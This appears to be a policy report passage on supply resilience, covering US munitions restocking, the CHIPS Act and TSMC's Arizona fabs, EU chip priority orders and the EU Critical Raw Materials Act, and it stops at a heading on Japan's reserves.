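The Army now wants 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite, where General Dynamics will pay to finish the work, and another 9,000 from new sources by December 2028. Together with the other three plants' goals, that would bring the total to 100,000 a month, three years late. The Army is also expanding the next stage of production, filling the shells. It awarded a $635 million contract for a new artillery complex at its Iowa ammunition plant, according to *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025). With this and other projects, it hopes to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027 (Army Times, 2026), but much of that capacity will go unused without more bodies.

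### Restarting the Stinger

The United States sent Ukraine more than 3,000 Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles for use against low-flying aircraft, and wanted to replace them quickly. Loidolt reports that the Pentagon received the money on May 1, 2022, and placed an order within 20 days. By the end of the month the manufacturer had a $624 million contract. The company first thought it could resume production in 2023, but it and the Pentagon later estimated that the missiles would arrive in mid-2026 at the earliest, about four years after the order.

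The United States had not bought a Stinger missile for 18 years. Its stocks were full, a program was extending the missiles' service life, and the Army was planning a successor. The production line had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders, often with rare components that the customer supplied.

The seeker was the main limit on how quickly production could restart. Several of its parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them first. Workers assemble the missile by hand, and most of those who knew how had retired. Rocket motors were also scarce. If the Army had bought a lifetime supply of the seeker parts while they were still available, it might have avoided the redesign, but it would still have had to train new workers and find motors.

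### What made other lines faster

Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other guided weapons that the United States gave to Ukraine. Production of the Javelin, an anti-tank missile, rose by only 14% from 2022 to 2024. Production of GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket, rose by 40%, and production of the newest Patriot interceptor more than doubled. The Patriot is far more complicated than the Javelin, so complexity does not explain the pattern. Neither does money spent after the invasion, since the Pentagon quickly ordered all four.

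Loidolt's explanation is earlier government purchases. The US Army and foreign customers ordered more than 26,000 GMLRS rockets between 2017 and 2021, which gave the manufacturer time to stockpile a critical chip and start developing a second supplier of rocket motors. The Army had also bought more than 1,000 of the newest Patriot missiles by 2021, and an expansion of their factory ran from 2019 to late 2022.

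Loidolt studied only four cases and did not choose them at random, so they cannot prove much. The Patriot's manufacturer was already planning to produce more before the invasion, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. The Javelin is the most informative case, because its production line was open. The line needed orders from the Army, the other services and foreign customers combined just to reach its minimum sustaining rate. When demand jumped, the missile's propulsion supplier could not keep up, and the line lacked workers and test equipment. Buying at the minimum rate avoids the need for a restart like the Stinger's, but it does not provide the capacity to expand quickly.

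### Interceptors and the war with Iran

US forces fired more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the first phase of the Iran war, while the United States received 172 in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). That phase lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire in April. By late July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS put the stock of THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than the Patriot, at 234 to 278, down from 452.

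The government keeps the true stockpile numbers secret, so CSIS derives its figures from budget documents and reported use. CNN's figures were quite different. According to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026), CNN reported that the war had used nearly 80% of the THAAD interceptors but only half of the Patriots. If CNN was right, about 90 THAAD interceptors were left.

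In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park estimated when stocks would return to prewar levels after the first phase. They expected the ship-launched SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors to recover by early 2029 and THAAD by the end of that year. Their figures for Patriots and two long-range ground-attack missiles, the Tomahawk and the JASSM, support Loidolt's argument about regular orders.

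| Missile | Used in the first phase | Average US purchases per year over the past decade | Time to restore the prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASSM | over 1,100 | nearly 500 | several months to a year |
| Patriot | over 1,000 | 225 | three years or more |
| Tomahawk | over 1,000 | 86 | until late 2030 |

The United States used similar numbers of all three munitions, but it can replace the JASSM years sooner because large earlier orders are still arriving. New orders take much longer. Manufacturers now often need 36 months or more to deliver the first missile, up from about 24. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* puts the total at about 52 months, including the time to turn Congress's funding into a contract and another year to complete the batch.

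The US government could rebuild its stock faster by making its allies wait. About half of Patriot production goes to other countries, and Cancian said in Task & Purpose's *It could take the US military 3 years to restock* that the White House could shorten the restocking time by keeping all new Patriots and THAAD interceptors. Japan has reportedly heard that its 400 Tomahawks may be late, and Switzerland threatened to buy a different air defense system when it learned that its Patriots might be delayed. For these customers, such a delay means that their supplier is withholding weapons, and an ally that wants to be safe from this needs its own stock or production line.

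### The contracts of 2026

CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes several large contracts that the Pentagon awarded in response. In June, Lockheed Martin received up to $35 billion to raise THAAD interceptor production from 96 a year to 400. In July, its contract for Patriot interceptors grew to as much as $58.6 billion, with the goal of raising production from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. In August, RTX received $22.9 billion to make more Tomahawks and $745 million for SM-3s.

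Some of the money is going to the lower-tier suppliers that limited production before. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, got a $4.7 billion deal connected with the Patriot expansion (Giangreco, 2026, *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*). In October Lockheed gave Boeing a multibillion-dollar contract for Patriot seekers (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *Boeing to accelerate PAC-3 MSE seeker output*). These deals are more promising than another assembly hall would be, although a seeker factory can also run short of smaller parts.

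Long-term funding is less certain. The Pentagon asked for 3,203 Patriots in its 2027 budget, but 92% of them depended on a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass. In November, GAO found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the armed forces require (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Without such a plan, it is hard to judge whether 2,000 Patriots a year is too many or too few.

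### Idle capacity, larger stocks or simpler weapons

In a short war, finished missiles matter most. Even a factory making 2,000 Patriots a year would have delivered only about 214 in the war's first 39 days, around a fifth of what US forces fired. Missiles also store better than most medicines because they last about 20 years. An army that can afford only one buffer against a war of a few weeks should buy more missiles.

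In a war that lasts for years, like the one in Ukraine, production capacity matters more than stockpiles. Restarting a closed line can take three years, and few armies could afford a stock that lasts that long. A line that already runs at a modest rate, with spare machines and a store of the parts that take longest to get, is more useful than a closed one. The government has to pay extra for the spare machines and parts, because a company that makes a few hundred missiles a year has no commercial reason to keep equipment for 2,000.

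That cost will become obvious once stocks are full. By the sustaining-rate formula, replacing expired missiles would keep a factory that makes 2,000 Patriots a year at full output only if its customers together held 40,000 Patriots. Otherwise much of the new capacity will be idle, and the Pentagon will have to pay to maintain it or let it close. The European Union's fee for reserved vaccine capacity is a possible model, although a Patriot factory has few other products to make in the meantime.

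Weapons that ordinary factories can build would avoid part of this problem. The LUCAS attack drone, which the United States copied from an Iranian design and used against Iran, took 18 months to develop and costs $35,000 to $55,000, according to different CSIS estimates. Anduril, a newer defense company, signed an agreement in May 2026 to supply low-cost cruise missiles and expects to deliver the first 1,000 in 2027. A Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. Anduril has yet to show it can meet its schedule, and after Mesquite the Pentagon has good reason to wait for the missiles before relying on it.

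These weapons are also less capable. LUCAS carries a 40-pound warhead, compared with 1,000 pounds for a JASSM. Commercial electronics tend to go out of production long before a weapon leaves service, so a cheap missile built with them could face the Stinger's parts problem sooner. An army might have to buy such weapons in smaller batches and keep updating the design, which would at least give the factory regular work.

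Simple designs are most useful against drones. The US Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones for less than $10,000 each, and every Iranian drone they destroy saves a more expensive missile. Against ballistic missiles, Cancian and Park see no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD. Lockheed has announced a Patriot interceptor that it expects to cost less than half as much as the current one, but until that missile works and is in production, armies have to rely on their existing stocks and factories.

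## The CHIPS Act and domestic semiconductor plants

A government that wanted to stockpile computer chips would first have to guess which ones it would need. Chips range from AI processors that cost tens of thousands of dollars to parts worth a few cents, and a machine usually works only with the exact models its engineers chose. Newkirk (2025) explains in *An "Open Foundational" Chip Design Standard and Buyers' Group* that even microcontrollers, the cheap chips that run things like window motors, differ in speed, connections and number of pins. A chip with 12 pins does not fit a circuit board made for eight. Most of these differences don't improve the finished product, but switching to another chip means redesigning the board. A manufacturer can therefore have dozens of chip companies to choose from and still depend on a single supplier for one part.

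Carmakers ran short of chips in 2021. They had canceled chip orders when sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, and electronics companies took over the factory time, as Christopher Ford recounts in *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*. Chinese companies were also stockpiling chips because they expected more US sanctions. The average wait for an order rose from 12 weeks to 17 by April 2021, and carmakers worldwide lost an estimated $210 billion in sales that year. According to Newkirk, a shortage of a 16-cent microcontroller stopped car production.

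The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors* cites a Commerce Department survey in which US manufacturers had only five days' worth of chips, down from about 40 three years earlier. Forty days' worth would have covered a five-week delay, but not the loss of a plant. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024. By the bridging rule, a customer waiting for such a plant would need more than four years' supply of every chip it uses. Chip designs age quickly, so many of those chips would be obsolete by the time the plant was ready.

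Newkirk proposes making cheap chips easier to store. Companies in several industries would agree on standard versions and use them in a share of their future designs. To give manufacturers a reason to build plants, the government would promise to buy these chips every year for at least five years. It would keep them in a reserve modeled on the one for oil. The plan would not help machines already in use, and Newkirk acknowledges that it could fail if different industries turn out to need different chips.

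### What the 2022 law pays for

The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip plants, known as fabs, or make inputs for them. Up to $6 billion of this could support loans and loan guarantees.

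By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, to 19 companies for 40 projects. TSMC was to receive up to $11.6 billion, including loans, Intel $7.9 billion, the memory maker Micron $6.2 billion and Samsung $4.7 billion. About 59% of the award money was for the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing, and only 10% for older and mid-range types. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, but in June 2026 there was still no public record of their final awards.

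The department negotiates milestones with each company and reimburses part of the company's spending as the company reaches them. The last milestone is due in October 2033. A company that never builds its plant gets nothing. But the payments stop once the plant is finished, whereas the European Union pays a yearly fee to keep vaccine capacity available.

The law also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on building and equipping a plant, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The credit may well cost more than the grants. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown to $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If half of that qualified at the higher rate, the credit would be worth about $46 billion, four times TSMC's grants and loans combined.

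Only plants that start construction before December 31, 2026, qualify. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4 (AMD, 2026) and has not said when production will begin. Demand for AI chips may be reason enough to build, but the deadline gives any company an incentive to start construction early.

The CHIPS Act bars companies that take grants from significantly expanding chip production in China or other "countries of concern," or from developing technology jointly there. Ford notes an exception for older chips, of the 28-nanometer generation and above. Congress also barred companies from spending the money on dividends or share buybacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023).

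### The government's stake in Intel

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs were a better way to attract factories. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that grants should cover "4% or less" of a project's cost. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that share by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million.

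In August 2025 Intel agreed to give the government 9.9% of the company in return for the release of $8.9 billion in grants. About $5.7 billion of this came from Intel's award for commercial plants, and the agreement freed the company from that award's milestones. The other $3.2 billion was for a separate program to make secure chips for the military, and that program's conditions still apply.

The government therefore gave up its main way of ensuring that Intel builds the plants. In return, it gained Intel shares it can sell and some protection against a breakup, because it can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel no longer owns at least 51% of its manufacturing business. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to deter such a sale. The arrangement may keep the factories under Intel's ownership, but it does not oblige Intel to finish the one in Ohio, which the company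 has postponed from 2026 to 2030.

### Arizona at the end of 2026

TSMC's Phoenix site is the best test of the law so far. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes that pack circuits more tightly.

| TSMC fab in Arizona | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building complete; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
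| Third | 2 nm and newer | Equipment due to arrive in September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm and newer | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
| Fifth | No process confirmed | Construction began in December 2026 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab has a yield (the share of its chips that work) comparable to that of the company's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the fab was also contributing to the company's profits by July 2026. Before it opened, many people doubted that an American plant could do either.

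AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that the chips are for Apple. Production began at about 10,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month, with a plan to reach 30,000, according to the encyclopedia article *TSMC Arizona*. At the initial rate, Apple's order would require more than 830 chips from every wafer. A wafer holds fewer phone processors than that, so the fab has probably expanded, unless many of the chips are smaller.

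TSMC's Arizona plants are still well behind its plants in Taiwan. The company began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, and its second Arizona fab will start making them almost five years later. Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible," but meeting 40% of US demand would require a smaller shift. TSMC plans to make 30% of its 2 nm and newer chips in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*.

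Other projects have been delayed. Micron's first plant in New York was pushed back from 2028 to late 2030, which county officials blamed on shortages of labor and supplies. Samsung and TSMC postponed fabs while they waited for their awards, so the slow review of applications delayed some of the capacity the law was supposed to create.

### From Phoenix to Taiwan and back

Engineers use American software to design the Nvidia processors that TSMC makes in Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC prints and etches the circuits onto a wafer in layers, which takes more than 1,000 steps for the newest chips, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*. Each processor then needs advanced packaging, which protects it and connects it to other components such as memory. TrendForce reported in 2025 that TSMC sent the first Arizona chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD to Taiwan for this step. A blockade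 of Taiwan could therefore leave American companies with working processors they could not put into a computer.

Amkor, an American chip-packaging company, is building a plant near Phoenix that could shorten the trip. It changed the site after residents objected to possible water pollution, though the city attributed the move to market demand and a larger project. The planned start of production is now 2028 instead of 2027.

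Packaging is only one of the foreign inputs. Ford lists the main suppliers for each stage of production.

| Input | Suppliers abroad | US suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Production machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA |
| Chemicals and materials | Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Showa Denko (Japan), SK Materials, Foosung (South Korea) | Dow, DuPont |
| Packaging and testing | ASE (Taiwan), UTAC (Singapore), JCET (China) | Amkor |

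An American company listed in the same row cannot always replace a foreign supplier. For example, only ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and a fab cannot quickly switch to a different chemical without risking its yield. A new plant in the United States protects its customers from a blockade of Taiwan, but production can still stop if one of these suppliers withholds parts or materials.

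The plants also depend on foreign engineers. In 2023 TSMC said it could not find enough Americans with the skills to install its equipment, and local construction unions objected when it planned to bring workers from Taiwan. That December, TSMC agreed to support training, and the unions agreed that some specialists would come from abroad. Federal awards include $293 million for training, about 1% of the total. An industry association expects 67,000 semiconductor jobs to go unfilled by 2030.

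Stockpiles can help with some of these dependencies, because one chemical or spare part serves many chip designs. In 2026, Taiwan's chipmakers asked their government to store helium and liquefied natural gas because of the war with Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese chip makers call on government to stockpile helium, liquid natural gas*. An American fab could also store gases, chemicals and minerals, but it would need enough of each.

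### What the insurance covers

Ford calls the subsidies an "insurance policy" against a blockade, war or natural disaster that cuts the United States off from Asian chips. They would also provide a base of workers and plants from which to expand. He does not expect the subsidies to prevent ordinary shortages. Even if the United States had made all its own chips in 2021, a shortage of window-control chips would probably still have delayed Ford Motor Company's pickup trucks.

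TSMC's Arizona fabs would not replace those window chips in a war either. Advanced fabs could make simple chips only at a prohibitive cost, and some chips that handle high voltages work worse when their parts are too small. Newkirk points out that a few companies concentrated in China make many of the cheap chips. The United States spent most of its award money on advanced chips, so hospital equipment, pumps and cars gained much less protection than phones and data centers.

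An ordinary year without a crisis still has a cost:

*yearly premium = subsidy ÷ years of operation + extra cost of producing at home.*

Suppose a $10 billion subsidy produces a plant that runs for 20 years, and its chips cost $1 billion a year more to make than they would in Taiwan. Ignoring interest, the premium is $1.5 billion a year. If the chance of losing Taiwan's supply is 2% a year, the plant is worth the premium if it would prevent at least $75 billion of losses when that happens. For comparison, carmakers lost $210 billion in sales in the 2021 chip shortage, when no country's supply was cut off. Lost sales overstate the damage, because some customers bought a car later. But the few advanced chips still available in a crisis would tend to go to the buyers who valued them most, so even a small domestic supply could prevent large losses if someone could package it.

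Unlike the vaccine centers in Baltimore and Texas, a commercial fab has regular work between emergencies, so its staff stay in practice and its customers pay most of the running costs. But those customers have also bought its output, so a fab at full capacity can supply a hospital equipment maker in a crisis only by diverting chips from other customers, and only if it makes the right kind.

### When demand or subsidies fall

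Customer demand has determined how quickly subsidized companies build, and a subsidy alone has not been enough to keep a project on schedule. TSMC and Intel both had federal awards. TSMC moved up production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027 because its customers wanted more AI chips. Intel said in July 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio plant if it could not find more buyers.

The 2026 results come from an extraordinary boom, with worldwide chip sales in March 79% higher than a year before. According to TrendForce (2026), TSMC does not normally add capacity for a process once it reaches the planned level, but it is adding 3 nm capacity because of AI. In a slump, a company would keep a finished fab open as long as sales covered its running costs, since it could not recover what it spent on construction. If it had to cut production, however, it would save more per chip at the plants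 that are most expensive to run.

Federal support is also running out. The law allows the Commerce Department to help with some operating costs, but fiscal year 2026 was the last year of its funding for new plants. Congress could extend the tax credit or pay a yearly fee for reserved capacity. A fee would cost less than building another fab, and Congress could make it conditional on the owner keeping certain production lines ready. If Congress does neither, the country will rely on customers to sustain the domestic capacity it would need in a supply disruption.

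### The dispute over cost

Critics of the subsidies can cite the industry's own estimates. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that building and running a fab for ten years costs 25% to 50% more in the United States than in Asia. In 2020 the association and the Boston Consulting Group projected that $50 billion of subsidies would give the country 14% of world capacity in 2030 instead of 10%. That is $12.5 billion for each additional percentage point. Some of the money may also have gone to plants that companies would have built anyway, since TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the law passed.

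The evidence is mixed on whether chip companies would have built as much without subsidies. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found that they had begun hiring in anticipation of subsidies by June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Companies that plan around a subsidy may well build less without it. TSMC's plans have grown since 2020, when it announced a single $12 billion plant, but AI demand explains part of that growth.

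Supporters accept that American chips cost more but argue that private companies will not pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Ford thinks the government should pay for it but also make the country a cheaper place to build, because otherwise "subsidies are a bridge to nowhere." There is some reason to expect costs to fall. TSMC expected its Arizona site to cost 50% more to operate than its base in Taiwan, and attributed perhaps half of the difference to a lack of nearby suppliers, service firms and workers. Each additional fab gives them more reason to move to Phoenix. The first fab's profits are encouraging but do not prove that costs have fallen, because customers may be paying the difference. In 2025 analysts expected TSMC to raise prices at its American plants, possibly by more than 10%.

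Subsidizing advanced chips is therefore fairly well justified, as long as packaging follows, but leaving cheap chips largely to the market is much harder to justify because a missing 16-cent part can also stop production.

### Priority orders in Europe

The European Union passed its own Chips Act in 2023, hoping to double its share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. It still makes less than 10% of the world's chips, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. In a 2025 report cited in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' special report* (2025), EU auditors judged the act "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach the target.

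The act also lets the EU change the order in which a subsidized plant serves its customers. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement that keeps this power and applies it to more companies. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a law firm's guide to the proposal, explains the procedure:

1. A national authority warns the Commission of a serious supply risk, and the Commission collects information from companies.
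2. If there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of a crisis, the Commission can ask the Council, which represents the member states, to declare one. The shortage must be severe enough to do serious harm to critical sectors such as health, energy or drinking water.
3. The Council decides by qualified majority. The crisis stage can last up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it.
4. The Commission can then order certain companies to put a critical customer's order first. It can also buy chips on behalf of two or more member states that ask it to, so that they do not bid against each other.

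Priority orders would bind companies that have special status under the law or accepted the duty in return for public support. The order takes precedence over existing contracts, so customers who have to wait cannot hold the company liable. The customer who benefits must have tried and failed to prevent the shortage on its own. A company can refuse if it is technically unable to make the product or if the order would threaten its survival.

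A company that ignores an order faces a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, or up to €150,000 a day for a company with €10 million in daily sales. The company could still find it worthwhile to pay the penalty if another customer offered enough for the same production time.

These orders also take time to work. If a new batch of chips takes 12 weeks, as was normal before 2021, a factory with five days' stock would run out 79 days before delivery, even if the Council acted at once. Chips already in production could arrive sooner, but only if they were the right model. A priority order therefore works best for customers that hold their own stock.

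The Commission also cannot order a plant outside the EU, such as one in Taiwan, to supply a German hospital. It could direct European producers of power chips, sensors and microcontrollers, which are among the EU's strengths, but those producers may depend on plants elsewhere. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes many of its chips in Europe and sends most of them to China for packaging. When a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments disrupted its deliveries in 2025, a priority order to a European fab would not have replaced the missing packaging.

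The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would extend support to packaging, materials and equipment, and create a platform for companies to share supply data. Participation would be voluntary for most companies, including those that only receive public support, but mandatory for some with a special status. The Commission also plans to publish detailed crisis procedures by the second quarter of 2027, when the EU's institutions hope to adopt the new law. On December 2, 2026, the European Committee of the Regions was still calling for changes in its *Chips Act 2.0* opinion. The 2023 act remains in force until a new one replaces it.

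## The EU Critical Raw Materials Act and mineral stockpiles

Chip plants, missile factories and carmakers all use metals that come from only a few countries. China supplies 97% of the EU's magnesium and Turkey 99% of its boron, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (2026). Many of these materials keep for years, so they are easier to store than vaccines or chips, but the Critical Raw Materials Act does not require anyone to hold a stock. It mostly encourages companies to open mines, refineries and recycling plants before a crisis, so that buyers have other suppliers.

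The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1252*, took effect in May 2024. It lists 34 critical raw materials, which are important to the economy and at high risk of supply disruption. The Act also classes 17 of them as "strategic" because they are needed for batteries, chips, weapons and similar technologies, and much of the Act applies only to these 17.

### Goals and duties

The Act sets four benchmarks for 2030:

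- EU mines should be able to extract at least 10% of the strategic materials that the EU uses in a year.
- EU plants should be able to process at least 40%.
- EU recyclers should be able to supply at least 25%.
- No single outside country should supply more than 65% of any one material.

All four are goals, and nobody pays a penalty for missing them. The binding parts of the Act are about procedures and information.

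| Provision | Who it applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The four benchmarks | The EU and its member states | Goal |
| Permit deadlines for strategic projects | National authorities | Duty |
| A supply-chain risk assessment every three years | Large companies in listed industries | Duty, if they can get the information |
| Reducing serious weaknesses | The same companies | Duty to "take efforts" |
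| Reporting on public stocks | Member states | Duty, with an exception for national security |
| Holding or releasing stocks | Member states | No duty |

The first three benchmarks measure capacity, or the most that plants could produce in a year. A smelter that has stopped because electricity is too expensive may therefore still count, and a plant that sells all its output to customers in Asia does count.

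Each of the three benchmarks is also a single figure for all the strategic materials together. The auditors estimated that the EU was already at about 8% for extraction, 24% for processing and 12% for recycling when it set the benchmarks. These are simple averages. The processing average includes 92% for cobalt and 72% for copper, but zero for lithium, magnesium, gallium, graphite, titanium and the rare earths used in magnets. The EU could reach an average of 40% without processing any of those six, as long as the other eleven averaged 62%.

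The auditors found no explanation in public or internal documents of how the Commission had chosen the numbers. They also found no method for weighing one material against another. The 65% limit is more useful because it applies to each material separately.

### Permits for strategic projects

A company can ask the Commission to recognize its mine or plant as a strategic project. The project must contribute meaningfully to the EU's supply, be technically feasible and meet environmental and social standards. The member state where it is located can block recognition. Recognition brings faster permits and help in finding lenders and customers, but the Act provides no EU money.

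National authorities have 27 months to decide on permits for a strategic mine, and 15 months for a plant that only processes or recycles. In exceptional cases they can add six months for a mine and three for a plant. The period starts when the authority accepts that the application is complete, and excludes the time the company spends preparing its environmental report and any court appeals.

Permits are only part of the delay. The auditors cite a study in which 127 mines worldwide took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to production, and note that opening a mine in Sweden can take more than 30 years. No affordable stock could cover such a wait under the bridging rule. A stock could more realistically cover the wait for a processing plant. If a plant needs 15 months for permits and two years for construction, a buyer must wait 39 months, but only 24 if the company obtained its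 permits before the crisis. An approved plan for an unbuilt plant is therefore an inexpensive way to prepare.

### What companies and governments must report

The duty to assess risks applies to companies with more than 500 employees and over €150 million in yearly sales that use strategic materials to make certain products, including batteries, aircraft, heat pumps, robots, drones and advanced chips. At least every three years, such a company has to find out where its materials come from, what could interrupt the supply and how badly an interruption would affect it. It has to present the results to its board only if its government requires it. If its suppliers will not tell it where they get their materials, it can rely on public information.

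Medical equipment is not on the list, but the European Commission's *RESourceEU Action Plan* (2025) names medical device makers among the companies rushing to find rare earth magnets. A hospital that buys scanners from one of these companies cannot assume that anyone has checked where the magnets come from.

Governments have to report how much of each strategic material they store, in what form and purity, and what rules apply to its release. The Commission then sets a safe level for the whole EU, measured in days of net imports, as the International Energy Agency does for oil. The Commission can advise a country to store more but cannot order this. When giving such advice, it must consider whether public stocks would discourage companies from holding their own.

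### Rare earth magnets, stage by stage

Rare earths are a group of metals that occur in the same ores. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, and those that must work at high temperatures usually also contain dysprosium or terbium. Electric cars, wind turbines and industrial robots use these magnets. Making a magnet takes four main stages, and the Act sets benchmarks for the first three.

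| Stage | What happens | Benchmark | EU capacity as a share of use, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | A mine digs up ore and concentrates it | 10% extraction | 0% |
| Separation | A chemical plant splits the mixture into pure oxides | 40% processing | 0% for processing as a whole |
| Metal making | A plant turns the oxides into metals and alloys | 40% processing | Included in the figure above |
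| Magnet making | A factory presses alloy powder into shape, heats it and magnetizes it | None | Not measured |

The Act sets no benchmark for magnets because the European Union defines processing as the steps that lead to a usable metal or alloy, which excludes the manufacture of parts. The definition of consumption also excludes materials inside imported products, so a country that buys finished magnets from China is counted as consuming hardly any rare earths.

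This makes the processing benchmark easy to reach. The Commission's figures imply that the EU uses about 19,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets a year, which contain about 5,700 tonnes of rare earths, or roughly 30% by weight. Suppose the EU makes 1,000 tonnes of these magnets and imports the other 18,000. If no other EU industry uses these metals and none are wasted, the EU's official consumption is the 300 tonnes in the magnets it makes. A plant that can process 120 tonnes a year would then meet the 40% benchmark, although this is only about 2% of the rare earths in the magnets the EU uses.

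If the EU then built enough factories to make all its own magnets, it would need 2,280 tonnes of processing capacity to meet the same benchmark. It would depend much less on imported magnets, but by the Act's measure its processing would have fallen from 40% to 2%.

The Act also treats the rare earths used in magnets as a single material. A plant that produced enough neodymium could satisfy the benchmarks for extraction and processing while the EU still imported all its dysprosium. China's export controls of April 2025, which tested these policies, covered dysprosium and terbium but not neodymium.

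Cobalt has the opposite problem, because EU refineries could process 92% of what the EU uses but EU mines could supply only 8%. Castellet Nogués (2026) reported in *L'Affaire Stockpile* that the Democratic Republic of Congo, the world's largest cobalt miner, was blocking exports in December 2026. Refineries are of little use if they can't import ore, just as stored crude was of little use in 2026 where refineries had shut down.

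### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Member states were slow to carry out even the binding parts of the Act. By November 2025, only 16 of the 27 had set up the single office for permits that the Act required by February 2025. Six had not submitted their plans for geological exploration, which were six months late.

The Commission chose 60 strategic projects in 2025, 47 of them in the EU. The auditors examined 19 and found only three under construction. Six were not due to reach full production until after 2030, and one not until 2039. Seven had no agreement to sell to an EU customer. Four of those seven were outside the EU, and external experts had warned the Commission that the lack of an agreement was a serious risk for them. One company filed for bankruptcy after the Commission had chosen its project.

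In October 2026 the Commission added 46 projects. It said that all the projects together could meet the EU's extraction, processing and recycling benchmarks for both rare earths and lithium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU critical raw materials drive may hit ambitious 2030 benchmarks* (2026). But only 17 of the projects chosen in 2025 had a construction permit. The forecast may match what the companies have planned, but with so few permits it is optimistic about 2030. It also gives little information about rare-earth magnets.

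The Commission and the auditors disagree about the results of the EU's partnerships with mineral-rich countries. The Commission says the partnerships are bringing concrete results, citing growth in imports of critical materials from Kazakhstan from about 32,000 tons in 2000 to 674,000 in 2024. However, the EU signed its first partnerships in 2021, so most of that period predates them. The auditors found that between 2020 and 2024, imports from the 14 partners they examined fell for 13 materials, rose for 13 and did not change for one. Their comparison is fairer, but it is still too early for most new mines to affect the figures.

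RESourceEU, which the Commission presented in December 2025, was an attempt to speed things up. Its main promises were to:

- mobilize €3 billion of EU funds within a year;
- create a European Critical Raw Materials Centre to buy materials jointly, help finance projects and manage stockpiles;
- start a trial stockpile with several member states in early 2026;
- restrict exports of magnet scrap, since less than 1% of rare earths in the EU are recycled.

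The Commission hoped to cut the EU's dependence on any single country for rare earths, battery materials and defense materials by 30% to 50% by 2029. It based this estimate on capacity that companies had announced.

Some of these plans need changes to the Act. The Commission asked for the power to make large companies diversify if they have serious weaknesses and do nothing about them, which would turn the weakest duty in the Act into a real mandate. On October 20, 2026, the European Parliament voted 470 to 83 for a package of amendments, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push export controls, €2b centre to secure critical resources* (2026). The Parliament wants the new center to be an independent agency with access to a €2 billion fund from the 2028–2034 budget, and it wants the Commission, instead of national governments, to decide which companies have to assess their risks. It still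 had to negotiate the final text with the member states.

A week later, the EU was also considering buying shares in mineral projects, according to MiningMX's *EU weighs equity stakes in critical-minerals projects to curb China reliance* (2026). France did not wait for a joint stockpile, and Euronews' *France to create strategic reserves of rare earths and critical metals* (2026) reported the French plan on November 24. The plan came out of a private meeting between President Macron and 15 leaders of defense, aerospace and car companies, according to Castellet Nogués. Member states that build separate reserves may bid against each other for the same small supply.

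### Japan's reserve and Project Vault

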